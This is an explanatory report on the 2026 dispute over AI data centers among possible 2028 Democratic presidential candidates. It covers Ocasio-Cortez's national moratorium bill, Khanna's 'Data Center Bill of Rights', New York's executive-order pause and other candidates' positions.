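# Data Centers and the 2028 Democratic Presidential Hopefuls

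## How data centers became an issue for the 2028 Democratic field

In 2026, AI data centers became a point of dispute among the Democrats whom news outlets consider possible candidates for president in 2028. Several had competed for these projects a year earlier. Representatives Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York and Ro Khanna of California have gone furthest in opposing them. Ocasio-Cortez's bill would halt construction nationwide until Congress regulates AI, and Khanna's resolution would let communities refuse a project. Most of the others who have taken a position would let technology companies keep building on conditions, chiefly that they pay for their own electricity and win local support. President Donald Trump wants construction to go faster.

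### What an AI data center is

A data center is a building full of servers that store data and run programs for users elsewhere. Ordinary data centers mostly handle storage and cloud services, while AI data centers hold clusters of high-performance computers. Lawfare reports that AI data centers need far more electricity and land, and in some places strain the water supply. Virginia has the world's highest concentration of data centers, which use 26 percent of the state's electricity. The national share is about 4 percent, which Lawfare expects to reach 7 to 12 percent by 2028. *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* (Cohen, 2026) cites another projection of 9.5 to 15.3 percent by 2030. The ranges are wide, probably because they depend heavily on which planned projects companies finish.

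Developers describe a data center's size by the maximum power it can draw, in megawatts (MW). The largest, which the industry calls hyperscale, can draw as much as a city. A campus that drew 1,000 MW for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, about as much as 830,000 American homes using 10,500 kilowatt-hours each. That is the most a campus of this size could use, and few facilities run at full load all year.

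The United States has more than 4,700 data centers, according to the count Cohen uses, which includes sites still under development. Most existing data centers are in urban areas, but companies plan to build most of the new ones in rural areas. County board members now often have to decide on projects the size of a power plant.

### Who decides whether a company can build

Local governments usually decide first, through zoning. A town or county can specify in its zoning code where data centers may go and how companies must build them, and it can attach conditions to permits. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that officials can later revoke a permit if the owner breaks its conditions.

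States control other permits and the tax code. Many have offered data center owners an exemption from sales tax on servers and other equipment, but PBS reports that governors in some states have now halted these exemptions. A state can also overrule a town's decision to block or allow a data center.

Utility regulators, mostly state commissions, approve what power companies charge, so they decide how data centers and other customers split the cost of new power lines and plants. In Texas, Republican Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to protect residents from higher bills.

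Congress has no routine part in approving a private data center. It could pass a national rule, which is what Ocasio-Cortez's bill would do.

This division of powers probably accounts for some of the disagreement among Democrats. A governor can withdraw a tax break or instruct an agency, but has to answer for the lost jobs if the company builds in another state. A House member in the minority can do little except introduce a bill, and takes less political risk in making large demands.

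The Trump administration has pushed hard for data center construction. Its AI Action Plan aimed to speed up approvals and strengthen the grid as part of a race with China, which the administration had made a central priority (Fortune, 2025). According to PBS, officials are also helping technology companies connect data centers to power plants and high-voltage lines, and want to turn Cold War uranium enrichment plants into joint sites for computing and power. Federal support also includes tax subsidies for data centers and a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which would supply Microsoft's data centers, according to the AI Now Institute. Some Republicans have not joined this push, including Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, who sided with local communities against data centers in early 2026.

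### From welcome to conditions

Democratic governors were recruiting data centers well before Trump began promoting them. JB Pritzker of Illinois signed tax breaks for them in 2019. Wes Moore of Maryland signed a bill in 2024 that removed obstacles to construction, and he vetoed another that would have funded a study of data centers' effects. Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania declared his state "all in on AI" in 2025, promoted a $20 billion investment by Amazon, and appeared onstage at a Pittsburgh AI summit that Trump attended. In October 2025, Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan announced a multibillion-dollar project for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and called it the largest economic project in her state's history. She expected it to create 2,500 union construction jobs and more than 450 permanent jobs on the site.

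Governors had plausible reasons to support data centers. They expected the projects to bring construction work and local tax revenue, and building trades unions liked the projects. They also reasoned that if companies were going to build data centers somewhere, their own states might as well get them.

By December 2025 the party had visibly split. Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* contrasted the governors who welcomed the industry with progressives who wanted to slow and regulate it. That week Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who leads the party's left, became the first member of Congress to call for a moratorium on data center construction. When reporters asked Democrats about the idea, most rejected it. A spokesperson for Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders's closest ally in the House, would not yet say whether the congresswoman supported a moratorium, but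 pointed to remarks in which she had blamed data centers for rising electricity costs and pollution.

The governors began to pull back from data centers in February 2026. Axios' *Top '28 Dems retreat on AI* attributes the change to a voter revolt over electricity bills and to fear for jobs. That month, Pritzker proposed suspending his state's tax incentives for two years, Shapiro asked for more oversight, and Moore published guidelines that a project must meet to get his support. Shapiro said he had not really changed his position, only formalized what he already expected of developers. Andy Beshear of Kentucky summed up the new position when he told Axios that developers should pay for all of their power, pay their fair share of taxes and "be embraced by the community." Pritzker, Shapiro and Moore, unlike Beshear, were on the ballot in 2026, which is a reason to think they were responding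 to voters at least as much as to new facts about data centers.

During the spring, the call for a moratorium spread from Sanders to Democratic House primaries. E&E News' *Data center moratorium a fault line in Dem primaries* found candidates in battleground districts backing one and pushing incumbents to toughen their positions. In Tennessee, Justin Pearson, a state representative challenging the incumbent Steve Cohen, said a federal moratorium was sound policy and could appeal to voters of both parties. In Michigan, the Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed held a rally in front of the campus that OpenAI and Oracle had started building in Saline Township, a project Whitmer had celebrated less than a year before. He wanted no further approvals until federal guardrails were in place, according to NPR's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines*.

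### The August survey

In August 2026 Axios asked nearly 20 possible candidates whether they supported a moratorium on AI data centers. It also asked about Sanders's more drastic demand that AI companies stop building machines humans cannot control, and about the risk that regulation would cause the United States to lose its lead in AI. Axios reported in *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* that about half of the hopefuls did not reply. None endorsed Sanders's halt to the technology, and only Ocasio-Cortez and Khanna had expressed support for any pause in data center construction.

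| 2028 hopeful | Position Axios reported in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, House, New York | Leads the House bill for a national moratorium |
| Ro Khanna, House, California | Supports a pause in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin |
| Mark Kelly, Senate, Arizona | No data centers in communities that don't want them |
| Chris Van Hollen, Senate, Maryland; Cory Booker, Senate, New Jersey | Support a bill to make data centers cover their own energy costs |
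| Rahm Emanuel, former mayor of Chicago | Wants faster permitting, with technology companies paying for grid upgrades |
| JB Pritzker, governor of Illinois | Has revoked tax breaks |
| Josh Shapiro, governor of Pennsylvania | His administration attacks "irresponsible" data centers |
| Chris Murphy, Senate, Connecticut | Pointed to an essay critical of Silicon Valley's ethics |
| Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom, Pete Buttigieg | Did not respond |

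Most hopefuls with a stated position on data centers therefore want conditions rather than a halt. Half the hopefuls did not answer the survey, which limits what it can show. Harris, the former vice president, and Newsom, the governor of California, may hold views they chose not to give a reporter in August. Still, the count of two hopefuls who support a pause is more reliable than the response rate suggests, because Axios looked for any expressed support, and a hopeful who wanted credit for backing a pause could have said so.

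Ocasio-Cortez wanted a pause everywhere, while Khanna wanted one only in three states where he said companies had forced data centers on communities. Axios noted that Khanna's position was a shift from his earlier stance. Emanuel came closest to arguing against a pause. He answered that a pause is fine, "but then what?" In his view, a pause only hides the country's energy needs unless the time is used to plan for them.

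Candidates on the ballot that November took bolder positions than the 2028 Democratic hopefuls, and some of the boldest were Republicans. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium on new data centers. Stacy Garrity, the Republican running for governor of Pennsylvania, supported a more loosely defined "pause." Amy Acton, the Democratic candidate for governor of Ohio, wanted a "conditional moratorium." New York had already passed a one-year moratorium on hyperscale data centers. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, told Axios that the Democratic hopefuls were being too cautious and asked what would happen if Vice President JD Vance endorsed a moratorium before they did. He said they might be waiting for the midterm results.

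Climate Power, a climate advocacy group, gave the national party committees similar advice that month. In a memo, it urged Democrats to campaign on the backlash against data centers, as Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* (2026) reported. The group did not choose between enforced guardrails and a temporary moratorium, the question on which the hopefuls disagree.

### The argument in *The Nation*

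On October 14, 2026, the left-wing magazine *The Nation* published an article by Ilana Cohen through its program for student journalists. The article opens with Ocasio-Cortez's response to Trump, who had said that only communities intent on being "backwards and poor" would resist AI data centers. Asked about his remark, she said, "How about we put one in Mar-a-Lago?", referring to Trump's club in Florida.

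Cohen uses the exchange to show a gap between the administration and the public, citing a Gallup poll in which about seven in ten respondents oppose data center construction. She argues that this opposition can broaden the Democratic coalition because it unites red and blue communities, and rural and urban ones. She expects them to unite over affordability, health and the local environment. She then presents Ocasio-Cortez's bill and Khanna's resolution as two "seemingly competing" visions, and asks which would serve communities better and which would attract more voters.

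The word "seemingly" is fair, because a politician can want both a national halt and a local right of refusal, even though they are different policies. Khanna's support for a pause in three states suggests that he partly wants both.

Cohen credits progressive Democrats, and 2028 hopefuls in particular, with having seen the opportunity, but that description fits only two people in the August survey. Although a majority of each party opposes data centers, this does not show that a rural Republican would vote for a Democrat because of the issue. The issue may not separate the candidates at all where the Republican also promises a pause, as Rogers did in Michigan. Cohen's argument looks stronger where the Republican stands with Trump, and stronger still for a presidential race, because the Republican nominee will have to defend or disown the administration's record.

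### The field in December 2026

By the time Cohen's article appeared, the argument over data centers had merged with a wider one over AI itself. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives. Several hopefuls responded within a day by calling for regulation. After the midterms, Beeton (2026) judged in *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* that both issues had mattered more in the election than most people expected.

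No major Democrat appears to have declared a presidential candidacy by early December. 2028 Tracker's *2028 Presidential Candidates* listed none from either major party on October 7. Several dozen Democrats who expect to work on campaigns told MS NOW that most contenders would wait until January at the earliest, according to Political Wire's *Inside the Democrats’ 2028 Shadow Campaigns* (2026). In the meantime, the contenders were courting donors and lining up staff. Mikie Sherrill, the governor of New Jersey and another possible candidate, put everybody's chances at about 10 percent in a Politico interview quoted in Political Wire's *Who Wants to Run in 2028?* (2026).

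The presidential field lost the sponsor of the national data center moratorium on December 8, when Ocasio-Cortez announced that she would run for the Senate in 2028 instead. In late November, NBC News had placed her and Harris at or near the top of early polls, according to Political Wire's *The 2028 Presidential Field Awaits AOC and Kamala Harris* (2026). She is seeking the seat of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, who had said two days earlier that he would retire, Boggs (2026) reported in *Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announces Senate bid days after Schumer bows out*. The Associated Press story in KSL's *Ocasio-Cortez announces 2028 campaign to replace Schumer, passing on presidential run* describes a void on the progressive side of the presidential contest. Unless another hopeful has changed position since August, Khanna is the only one left who supports a construction pause of any kind.

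## Ocasio-Cortez's proposal: stop building until Congress regulates AI

Ocasio-Cortez wants to stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers anywhere in the country until Congress passes a list of laws regulating AI. She and Sanders announced the bill on March 25, 2026. Sanders introduced it in the Senate that day as S. 4214, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on June 24. Both bills are titled the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), and their operative clauses match.

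### Origins of the bill

The demand for a national halt began outside Congress. In October 2025, Food & Water Watch, an environmental advocacy group, called for a full moratorium on approving and building data centers. It was likely the first national organization to do so, according to its own *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025). In December more than 230 groups made the same demand in a letter to Congress, and Sanders took it up. He appeared to be the only member to do so at first, according to Portuondo's *Data center moratorium gains traction among Hill progressives* (2026). By March a handful of progressives had joined him, including Representative Maxwell Frost of Florida.

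The groups had cited energy, water and other environmental harms. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez kept those concerns but made regulating AI the main purpose of their bill. Of the bill's 16 opening findings, 15 are predictions and warnings about AI from people such as Elon Musk and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The other concerns a data center Mark Zuckerberg is building in Louisiana, which will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans, according to the bill.

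The outside campaign kept growing in June 2026, when more than 520 organizations signed a second letter asking Congress to halt new hyperscale data centers, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Several of them formed the Stop Data Centers Coalition the same day. Common Dreams reported that one organizer at the launch wanted the public to consider "not how, but if" the industry can operate responsibly. That leaves open a permanent ban, which goes further than the bill's sponsors have gone.

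### Which facilities the halt would cover

Under the bill, a facility of any size counts as an AI data center if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale." A facility also counts, whatever its use, if it can draw more than 20 MW and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers, about the average demand of 17 American homes, or cools its hardware with liquid. High-power racks and liquid cooling are both common in AI computing. The halt would therefore not apply to a large air-cooled storage center with ordinary racks unless its owner also ran AI there at scale.

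The bill does not define "at scale," so the owner of a 5 MW building used to answer chatbot queries could not tell from the text whether the halt applied. A court would probably have to decide. The bill does count connected sites under common ownership as one facility, so a developer could not avoid the 20 MW test by splitting up a campus.

Work on a covered facility may not "commence or proceed," so builders would have to stop projects already under way, including the OpenAI and Oracle campus in Saline Township, Michigan. The halt also applies to "upgrading" existing AI data centers, another term the drafters left undefined. The bill counts server racks as part of the data center, so replacing old racks with faster ones might be an upgrade. If so, companies could keep running their existing AI data centers but could not modernize them, a much stricter limit than a ban on new buildings. The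 sponsors' summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), describes a ban on building or upgrading "all new AI data center projects," so a reader could easily miss the effect on existing ones.

### What would end the halt

Congress would have to enact three kinds of safeguard before construction could resume:

- The federal government reviews AI products before companies release them, and approves only those that are safe and effective.
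- Workers benefit from AI's economic gains, through policies that prevent job displacement and share the companies' wealth with the public.
- New and upgraded AI data centers do not raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. They create union jobs and receive no government subsidy, and the communities they would affect can approve or reject them.

One of these laws must also expressly terminate the moratorium. The moratorium has no end date, so it would be permanent if Congress never acted. A partial measure, such as a law that only made data centers pay for their own power, would leave it in place.

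Some of the conditions would be very hard to meet as written. The bill specifies no tax rate or fund for sharing wealth and no test for whether a policy has prevented job losses. Read literally, the climate condition could rule out any data center that gets some of its electricity from a gas plant.

However, the list of safeguards would not bind a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium without enacting any of them. The bill's more important effect would be to change who gains from deadlock. Companies can now keep building while Congress does nothing. Under the moratorium, they would need a new law to build again, which would give them a reason to accept regulation. It would also give them a reason to lobby for simple repeal, which they would presumably try first.

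Emanuel objected to a pause by asking, "but then what?" The bill's sponsors have partly answered him by saying in some detail what they want Congress to do during the pause. But Emanuel was asking about the country's energy needs, and his objection still holds there because nothing in the bill would get a power plant or transmission line planned or built.

The bill would require the secretary of energy to publish quarterly reports on each AI data center's energy use, infrastructure needs, water use, emissions, noise, cooling chemicals, financing, wages and job numbers. The reports would also include the owner's agreements with utilities and governments. Grid planners could use this information, and so could residents who have complained about secret deals. The secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fines for companies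 that build despite the moratorium.

### The ban on exporting hardware

From the day the bill became law, the secretary of commerce would have to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training and running AI models at scale, to any country without comparable safeguards. The ban would cover computers, networking equipment and data storage as well as advanced chips. Since the United States would not yet have these safeguards, it is hard to see which country would qualify at first. American allies would probably lose access along with China.

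The sponsors present the export ban as a way to stop a race between countries. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Bernie Sanders's office, describes a contest to be first "to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs" or to build an AI that destroys the planet. The ban also addresses a weakness in the bill's findings, which cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as open to a pause or slowdown. Both men made their support conditional on other countries slowing down too, and an American construction halt does not meet that condition. The export ban puts pressure on other governments to meet it, though how much depends on whether AI companies could build abroad with other hardware.

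### The sponsors' case

Sanders argues that the public has no say over a technology that will reshape people's lives. "Congress is way behind where it should be," he said in March. He also objected to letting a few "billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" decide the future of the economy and democracy. His office said the bill would slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up."

Ocasio-Cortez puts more weight on harm that has already happened. Her examples were the immigration agency ICE using AI companies' tools to surveil Americans, people using AI to make sexual deepfakes of women and children, and data centers raising electricity bills. She said all of this happened "because of the absence of federal legislation to regulate AI."

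There is a reasonable argument for targeting data centers. Voters cannot remove the head of an AI company, and people who refuse to use AI still live with its effects. But construction is one of the few points at which a government can delay an AI company, because a data center is large, fixed in place, and needs permits and a grid connection. When the sponsors announced the bill, they counted more than 100 communities that had already enacted moratoriums, and 12 states were considering statewide ones.

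But only one of Ocasio-Cortez's three examples, the electricity bills, comes from building data centers. A construction halt would not take down a deepfake tool or cancel an ICE contract, because existing data centers would keep running. It would address those harms only if it forced Congress to regulate.

A narrower law might be enough to address electricity bills. In Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), Matt Hasan, an economist and AI strategist, agreed that AI companies should not pass infrastructure costs to ordinary customers but called a national moratorium "a blunt and economically costly response." He would instead make developers pay the added costs of power. His proposal would not address Sanders's complaint about who controls AI.

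The sponsors' pitch had changed slightly by the time the bill reached the House. In March, Sanders's office warned of AI products that threaten "the future of humanity." The matching line in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, refers instead to "long-term economic and social stability," though the original phrase is still in the bill. Perhaps her office thought House members would find economic worries easier to defend to their constituents.

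### The New Republic's objection

*What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers*, published in The New Republic the week after the announcement, supports a moratorium but argues that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez have framed it badly. Their bill emphasizes redistribution, job displacement and climate, while people fighting data centers locally talk about water, land, electricity and who gets to decide. The author, who is from a rural county in North Carolina, worries that rural conservatives will come to see a moratorium as "someone else's cause" and that the local coalitions, which include Republicans, will break up.

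The essay's example is Lee County, North Carolina, where nearly 200 residents came to a commissioners' meeting to demand a moratorium on a data center that would run on fracked gas. The project would have served a cryptocurrency mine. The Moratorium Act might not cover it unless the site exceeded 20 MW and had dense racks or liquid cooling.

The criticism is a little unfair to the bill, which requires that communities be able to approve or reject data centers. But that is one condition among many, and it would apply only after the halt ended. Until then, a county that wanted a data center could not have one. If the people who live with the consequences should decide, as the essay argues, then that county has as much right to decide as Lee County does. The principle fits the local right of refusal that Khanna proposes better than a national ban.

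Some evidence since then suggests that a moratorium can still attract Republicans. After his party's midterm losses, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called on fellow Republicans to pass a data center moratorium before they lost their Senate majority. Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas had said in July that he would "certainly support" local moratoriums. Neither senator has endorsed the wealth sharing or union rules in the Sanders bill, so the author may still be right to worry about the framing.

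### Support in Congress

Nine House Democrats joined Ocasio-Cortez when she introduced the bill: André Carson of Indiana, Steve Cohen of Tennessee, Jesús García of Illinois, Dan Goldman of New York, Adelita Grijalva of Arizona, Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, Terri Sewell of Alabama, Rashida Tlaib of Michigan and Bonnie Watson Coleman of New Jersey. Khanna did not join them. Cohen may have felt some pressure because his primary challenger, Justin Pearson, had endorsed a federal moratorium that spring.

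Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed the idea the same day, saying he was "in favor of a national AI data center moratorium," in remarks on the committee Democrats' website. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, did not endorse it. "That's certainly not a position that I've articulated at this moment," he told Politico. Siegel and Portuondo (2026), in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, described the policy as still "radioactive" among many of Pallone's colleagues.

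Pallone then softened his position. In a July interview for E&E News' *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, he said he would pursue federal guardrails first and keep a moratorium in reserve as a threat. His preference matters because H.R. 9442 went to his committee and to Foreign Affairs. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a page on the bill-tracking site LegiScan, listed no further action on it by late August. The Senate version was still in the Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan.

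The midterms strengthened the sponsors' position by giving Democrats a large House majority and control of the Senate. Sanders posted, "no more excuses, Democrats must deliver." On November 17, McGovern and Chellie Pingree of Maine called for a national moratorium at a Food & Water Watch press conference outside the Capitol. Two members-elect, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan, joined the call, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). McGovern is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the House floor. Pingree is in line to chair the subcommittee that funds the Interior Department.

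The bill is unlikely to become law soon. In PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), the Associated Press judged in March that it was unlikely to advance in either chamber. Both versions lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Even if the new House passed one, a Senate minority could filibuster it. Trump, who wants faster construction, would almost certainly veto it, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber.

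Trump said he would have signed a bill by Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, to make technology companies pay for the power plants and infrastructure their data centers need, Newsweek reported. The Senate blocked the bill. Such a law would satisfy part of one condition in the Moratorium Act.

The veto also weakens Pallone's plan, because companies have little reason to fear a construction halt that Congress cannot impose before 2029. The threat could still influence companies planning projects that take years to build, if they thought the next president might sign a moratorium. Ocasio-Cortez would have been the obvious candidate to promise that. Without her in the race, the threat depends on whether another hopeful will promise to sign one.

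### New York's pause

Ocasio-Cortez's home state, New York, has already tried a smaller halt. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, imposed a data center moratorium through Executive Order 62, which she signed on July 14, 2026, while a stricter bill from the legislature remained unsigned. Some accounts call the moratorium a law, though it is an executive order, and the law firm Davis Polk used the word "enacts" in the title of its client note, *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026).

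| | Moratorium Act in Congress | Hochul's order | New York legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities covered | Any size if AI runs there "at scale"; above 20 MW with dense racks or liquid cooling | 50 MW or more | 20 MW or more |
| What stops | Construction and upgrading, including work under way | Discretionary state environmental permits | New approvals from the state environmental agency |
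| What ends the halt | Congress enacts the safeguards and expressly ends it | The state completes an environmental review | One year passes after the governor signs |
| Status in early December 2026 | In committee | In force | Awaiting Hochul's decision |

The order bars the state's Department of Environmental Conservation from issuing discretionary permits for new or expanded data centers that can draw at least 50 MW. Projects whose applications the department had deemed complete before July 14 can go ahead, as can those that need only local approval, according to Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The order exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* also lists quantum computing and the Empire AI research consortium among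 the exemptions.

Hochul gave a practical reason, saying "Progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). By May, developers had asked to connect data centers needing nearly 12,000 MW to New York's grid, with more than 8,000 MW of that requested in 2025.

New York must study the effects of large data centers during its pause. The Department of Public Service had 60 days to open a proceeding on them and must take public comment, according to Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers*. The department must then complete an environmental impact statement covering the grid, water, air quality and community health. The state's economic development agency also had 60 days to write guidance for towns negotiating benefits from developers, such as child care or direct payments. This is a better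 answer to Emanuel's question than the federal bill, because the state must use the time to examine the grid.

The length of Hochul's pause is less certain than most reports suggest. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) gave it as up to one year, but Foley, a law firm, notes that the order has no fixed deadline and that a year is Hochul's own estimate of how long the review will take. Like the Moratorium Act, the order ends when a condition is met, not on a set date. Hochul's own agencies can meet that condition by finishing the review, while Ocasio-Cortez's halt would last until a divided Congress regulated AI.

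The legislature had passed its bill on June 4. Besides the lower threshold, the bill would create separate electricity and water rates for large data centers and require a public hearing before the state approved one. It would exempt projects that had started construction by the day it took effect, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*.

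A Hochul aide called the bill complicated and said an order was the fastest way to act while talks continued. In *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*, the law firm Hodgson Russ expected a veto by the end of the year. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* that State Senator Kristen Gonzalez spoke on December 2 at a rally over the bill, which was on its way to Hochul's desk. Many upstate residents and environmental advocates want the governor to sign it.

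## Khanna's proposal: let communities refuse

Ro Khanna wants towns and counties to be able to turn down a data center without the state overruling them. He introduced H. Res. 1471, *Expressing the sense of the House of Representatives* (2026), on August 3 and announced it three days later as a "Data Center Bill of Rights." Unlike Ocasio-Cortez's moratorium, his proposal would let companies keep building wherever the community agreed.

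### What the resolution contains

The resolution would record the House's opinion, or "sense," that Congress should enact a Data Center Bill of Rights. Even if it passed, it would not bind developers or anyone else, and members would still have to write and pass the law itself. The House can adopt such a resolution without the Senate or the president, so the incoming Democratic majority could do so in 2027 if Khanna reintroduced it.

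Khanna's text lists ten rights, beginning with rights to refuse data centers. A community could keep them out of residential areas and at least 2,500 feet from any home, school, hospital, nursing home or childcare center. It could also reject any proposed data center through a "transparent community process." Counties and municipalities could prohibit or regulate data centers without being overridden by a higher level of government (preemption). States could pause construction until they had protected electricity bills and water supplies and given communities a say.

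Before approving a project, communities would also receive an independent public report on its effects on electricity demand, utility bills, health, noise, air pollution, consumer prices, rents and housing. The report would count the expected jobs and estimate the local economic impact over ten years. The operator would have to tell the local water provider how much water it expected to use, obtain a written finding that the supply could support the project, and publish its usage twice a year.

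The other rights mostly concern money. Households and small businesses could demand that their electricity rates not rise. Developers would sign enforceable agreements to support, for example, affordable housing, waterworks and local venture capital. A company that broke the labor or transparency conditions would have to repay any tax exemption or subsidy it had received.

Khanna does not define "community," the most important term in his proposal. It could mean a borough council, a county commission, a school district or the people who live close enough to hear the cooling fans. Counties and municipalities would both keep the power to prohibit data centers, so presumably either could block a project that the other wanted. A state could not overrule a town's refusal, but a statewide pause would still block a project the town had approved.

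A binding version would also face a legal difficulty. Towns and counties get their powers from their states, so some states would probably challenge a federal law that stopped them from overruling their own towns.

### The 2,500-foot buffer

Khanna took the 2,500-foot distance from a dispute over fracking. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer, in *A new federal 'Data Center Bill of Rights'* (2026), that he had learned of it in Washington County, Pennsylvania, where people wanted gas wells kept at least that far from homes. A grand jury report that Shapiro released in 2020, as state attorney general, had recommended the same buffer, but Pennsylvania kept its 500-foot minimum. Khanna accepts that data centers do not pose the same hazards as gas wells, so research on their noise and exhaust might support a different distance.

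Under a 2,500-foot limit, a single house would rule out a circle of about 450 acres, compared with 18 acres under the 500-foot limit for gas wells.

Almost no suburban land would remain open to data centers. The 450 acres around one house have room for about 1,800 quarter-acre lots, and a house on any of them would rule out its own 450-acre circle. To find one permitted spot, a developer would need an area nearly a mile across with no home, school or hospital. A large airport or quarry might qualify.

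Open country would have more land outside the circles, but less than one might expect. If homes were scattered at random, the share outside every circle would be e^(−0.704*n*), where *n* is the number of homes per square mile.

| Homes per square mile | Land more than 2,500 feet from any home |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

Homes cluster along roads and in villages, so these figures understate the gaps between them. But a developer needs more than a single permitted spot. A square 400-acre campus would need about 1,800 acres free of homes, including the campus itself.

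The resolution does not specify whether the 2,500 feet is measured from the property line or from the buildings. The choice would matter a lot in Effingham County, Georgia, where OpenAI plans a 1,400-acre site across the street from a resident. The site would fail if the distance were measured from the property line. If it were measured from the buildings, a square site of that size would have about 180 acres in the middle far enough from any neighbor to build on. The rule would then favor companies that can afford very large sites.

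An automatic buffer would therefore push projects into sparsely populated areas, where companies already plan to build most new data centers. Fewer people would live beside a data center, but a larger share of them would be rural. That would fit poorly with the alliance of rural and urban voters that Cohen hopes for.

It is unclear whether Khanna wants the buffer to be automatic. His office's announcement, *Rep. Khanna Introduces Data Center Bill of Rights* (2026), describes a call for "prohibiting" data centers within 2,500 feet, but the resolution gives communities the right to ban them there. If the ban is optional, it adds little to the right to reject any project, and a suburb that wanted a data center could still have one.

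### Khanna's move toward pauses

Khanna has represented Silicon Valley since 2017, and several companies building data centers are in his district. He grew up in Bucks County, outside Philadelphia, and in July 2026 he began a tour of 15 Pennsylvania counties. At the first stop he said, "There should be rights in America to resist these data centers," according to the Lewistown Sentinel (2026).

He was already working on the proposal, but people on the tour raised data centers more than any other issue. "I was surprised by the anger about it in Pennsylvania," he told The Philadelphia Inquirer. He had met only pockets of opposition in other states. He was also struck by how little residents were getting in return. Gas companies had at least offered landowners royalty checks, he said, while data center developers simply announced that they would build.

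After the tour, Khanna called for a pause in Pennsylvania until the state adopted protections and local controls. By August 23 he also supported pauses in Michigan and Wisconsin, according to Axios (2026). His resolution includes statewide pauses, but they fit poorly with local choice because a town that wanted a data center would also have to wait.

All three are presidential swing states, so Khanna may have had 2028 in mind. He could still lose support at home over the position. "Some of my own constituents aren't going to like that," he said of a pause.

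### Kelly and Warnock

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona holds the simplest version of this view, telling Axios in August that there should be no data centers in communities that don't want them. Two cities in his state had already rejected projects. Tucson turned down a data center for Amazon, and three months later Chandler's council unanimously rejected a $2.5 billion AI data center that former senator Kyrsten Sinema supported. Quartz reported that the votes reinforced Kelly's belief that technology companies must change their approach or face a wider revolt.

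Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia, whom Axios lists among the possible contenders, went further on August 28. He visited the site of OpenAI's planned data center in Effingham County, a $20 billion project that would need 3,200 MW, and called for a statewide moratorium. Ocasio-Cortez is out of the presidential field, which leaves at least two hopefuls who have called for a pause, Khanna and Warnock.

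Georgia's own government would have to impose the moratorium Warnock wants. It could then exempt a project that met five conditions, according to the Office of Sen. Raphael Warnock, in *Warnock Visits Future OpenAI Data Center Site, Calls for Statewide Moratorium*:

- Water and electricity bills do not rise because of the data center.
- The developer gets no "sweetheart" tax break.
- Nobody signs a nondisclosure agreement.
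- The data center causes no air or water pollution.
- The developer is clear about noise and light.

A campus with diesel backup generators could hardly meet the pollution condition as written. Warnock's list also omits a local vote, so he relies less on consent than Khanna or Kelly does. His main complaint in Effingham was secrecy.

Effingham is a difficult case for anyone who thinks local consent is enough, because county officials had agreed to the project. Critics told The Current that the officials held no public hearings (*Warnock calls for data center moratorium in Georgia*, 2026). One commissioner told two voters that he had been skeptical until he visited a data center and found it quieter than a machine shop. He then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the visit while it was negotiating with the county (*2 Effingham voters quiz their commissioner*, The Current, 2026).

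The commissioner may still have been right about the project. He expected OpenAI to become the county's largest taxpayer, and the local development authority and chamber of commerce told WSB-TV that the county should not lose sight of the opportunity. But residents had no chance to weigh that benefit before their officials agreed to the deal. *Data Centers and Community Priorities* (Caltech LCSSP, 2026) found that communities elsewhere also objected to learning of important decisions after projects were well under way, in addition to the burdens of the data centers themselves.

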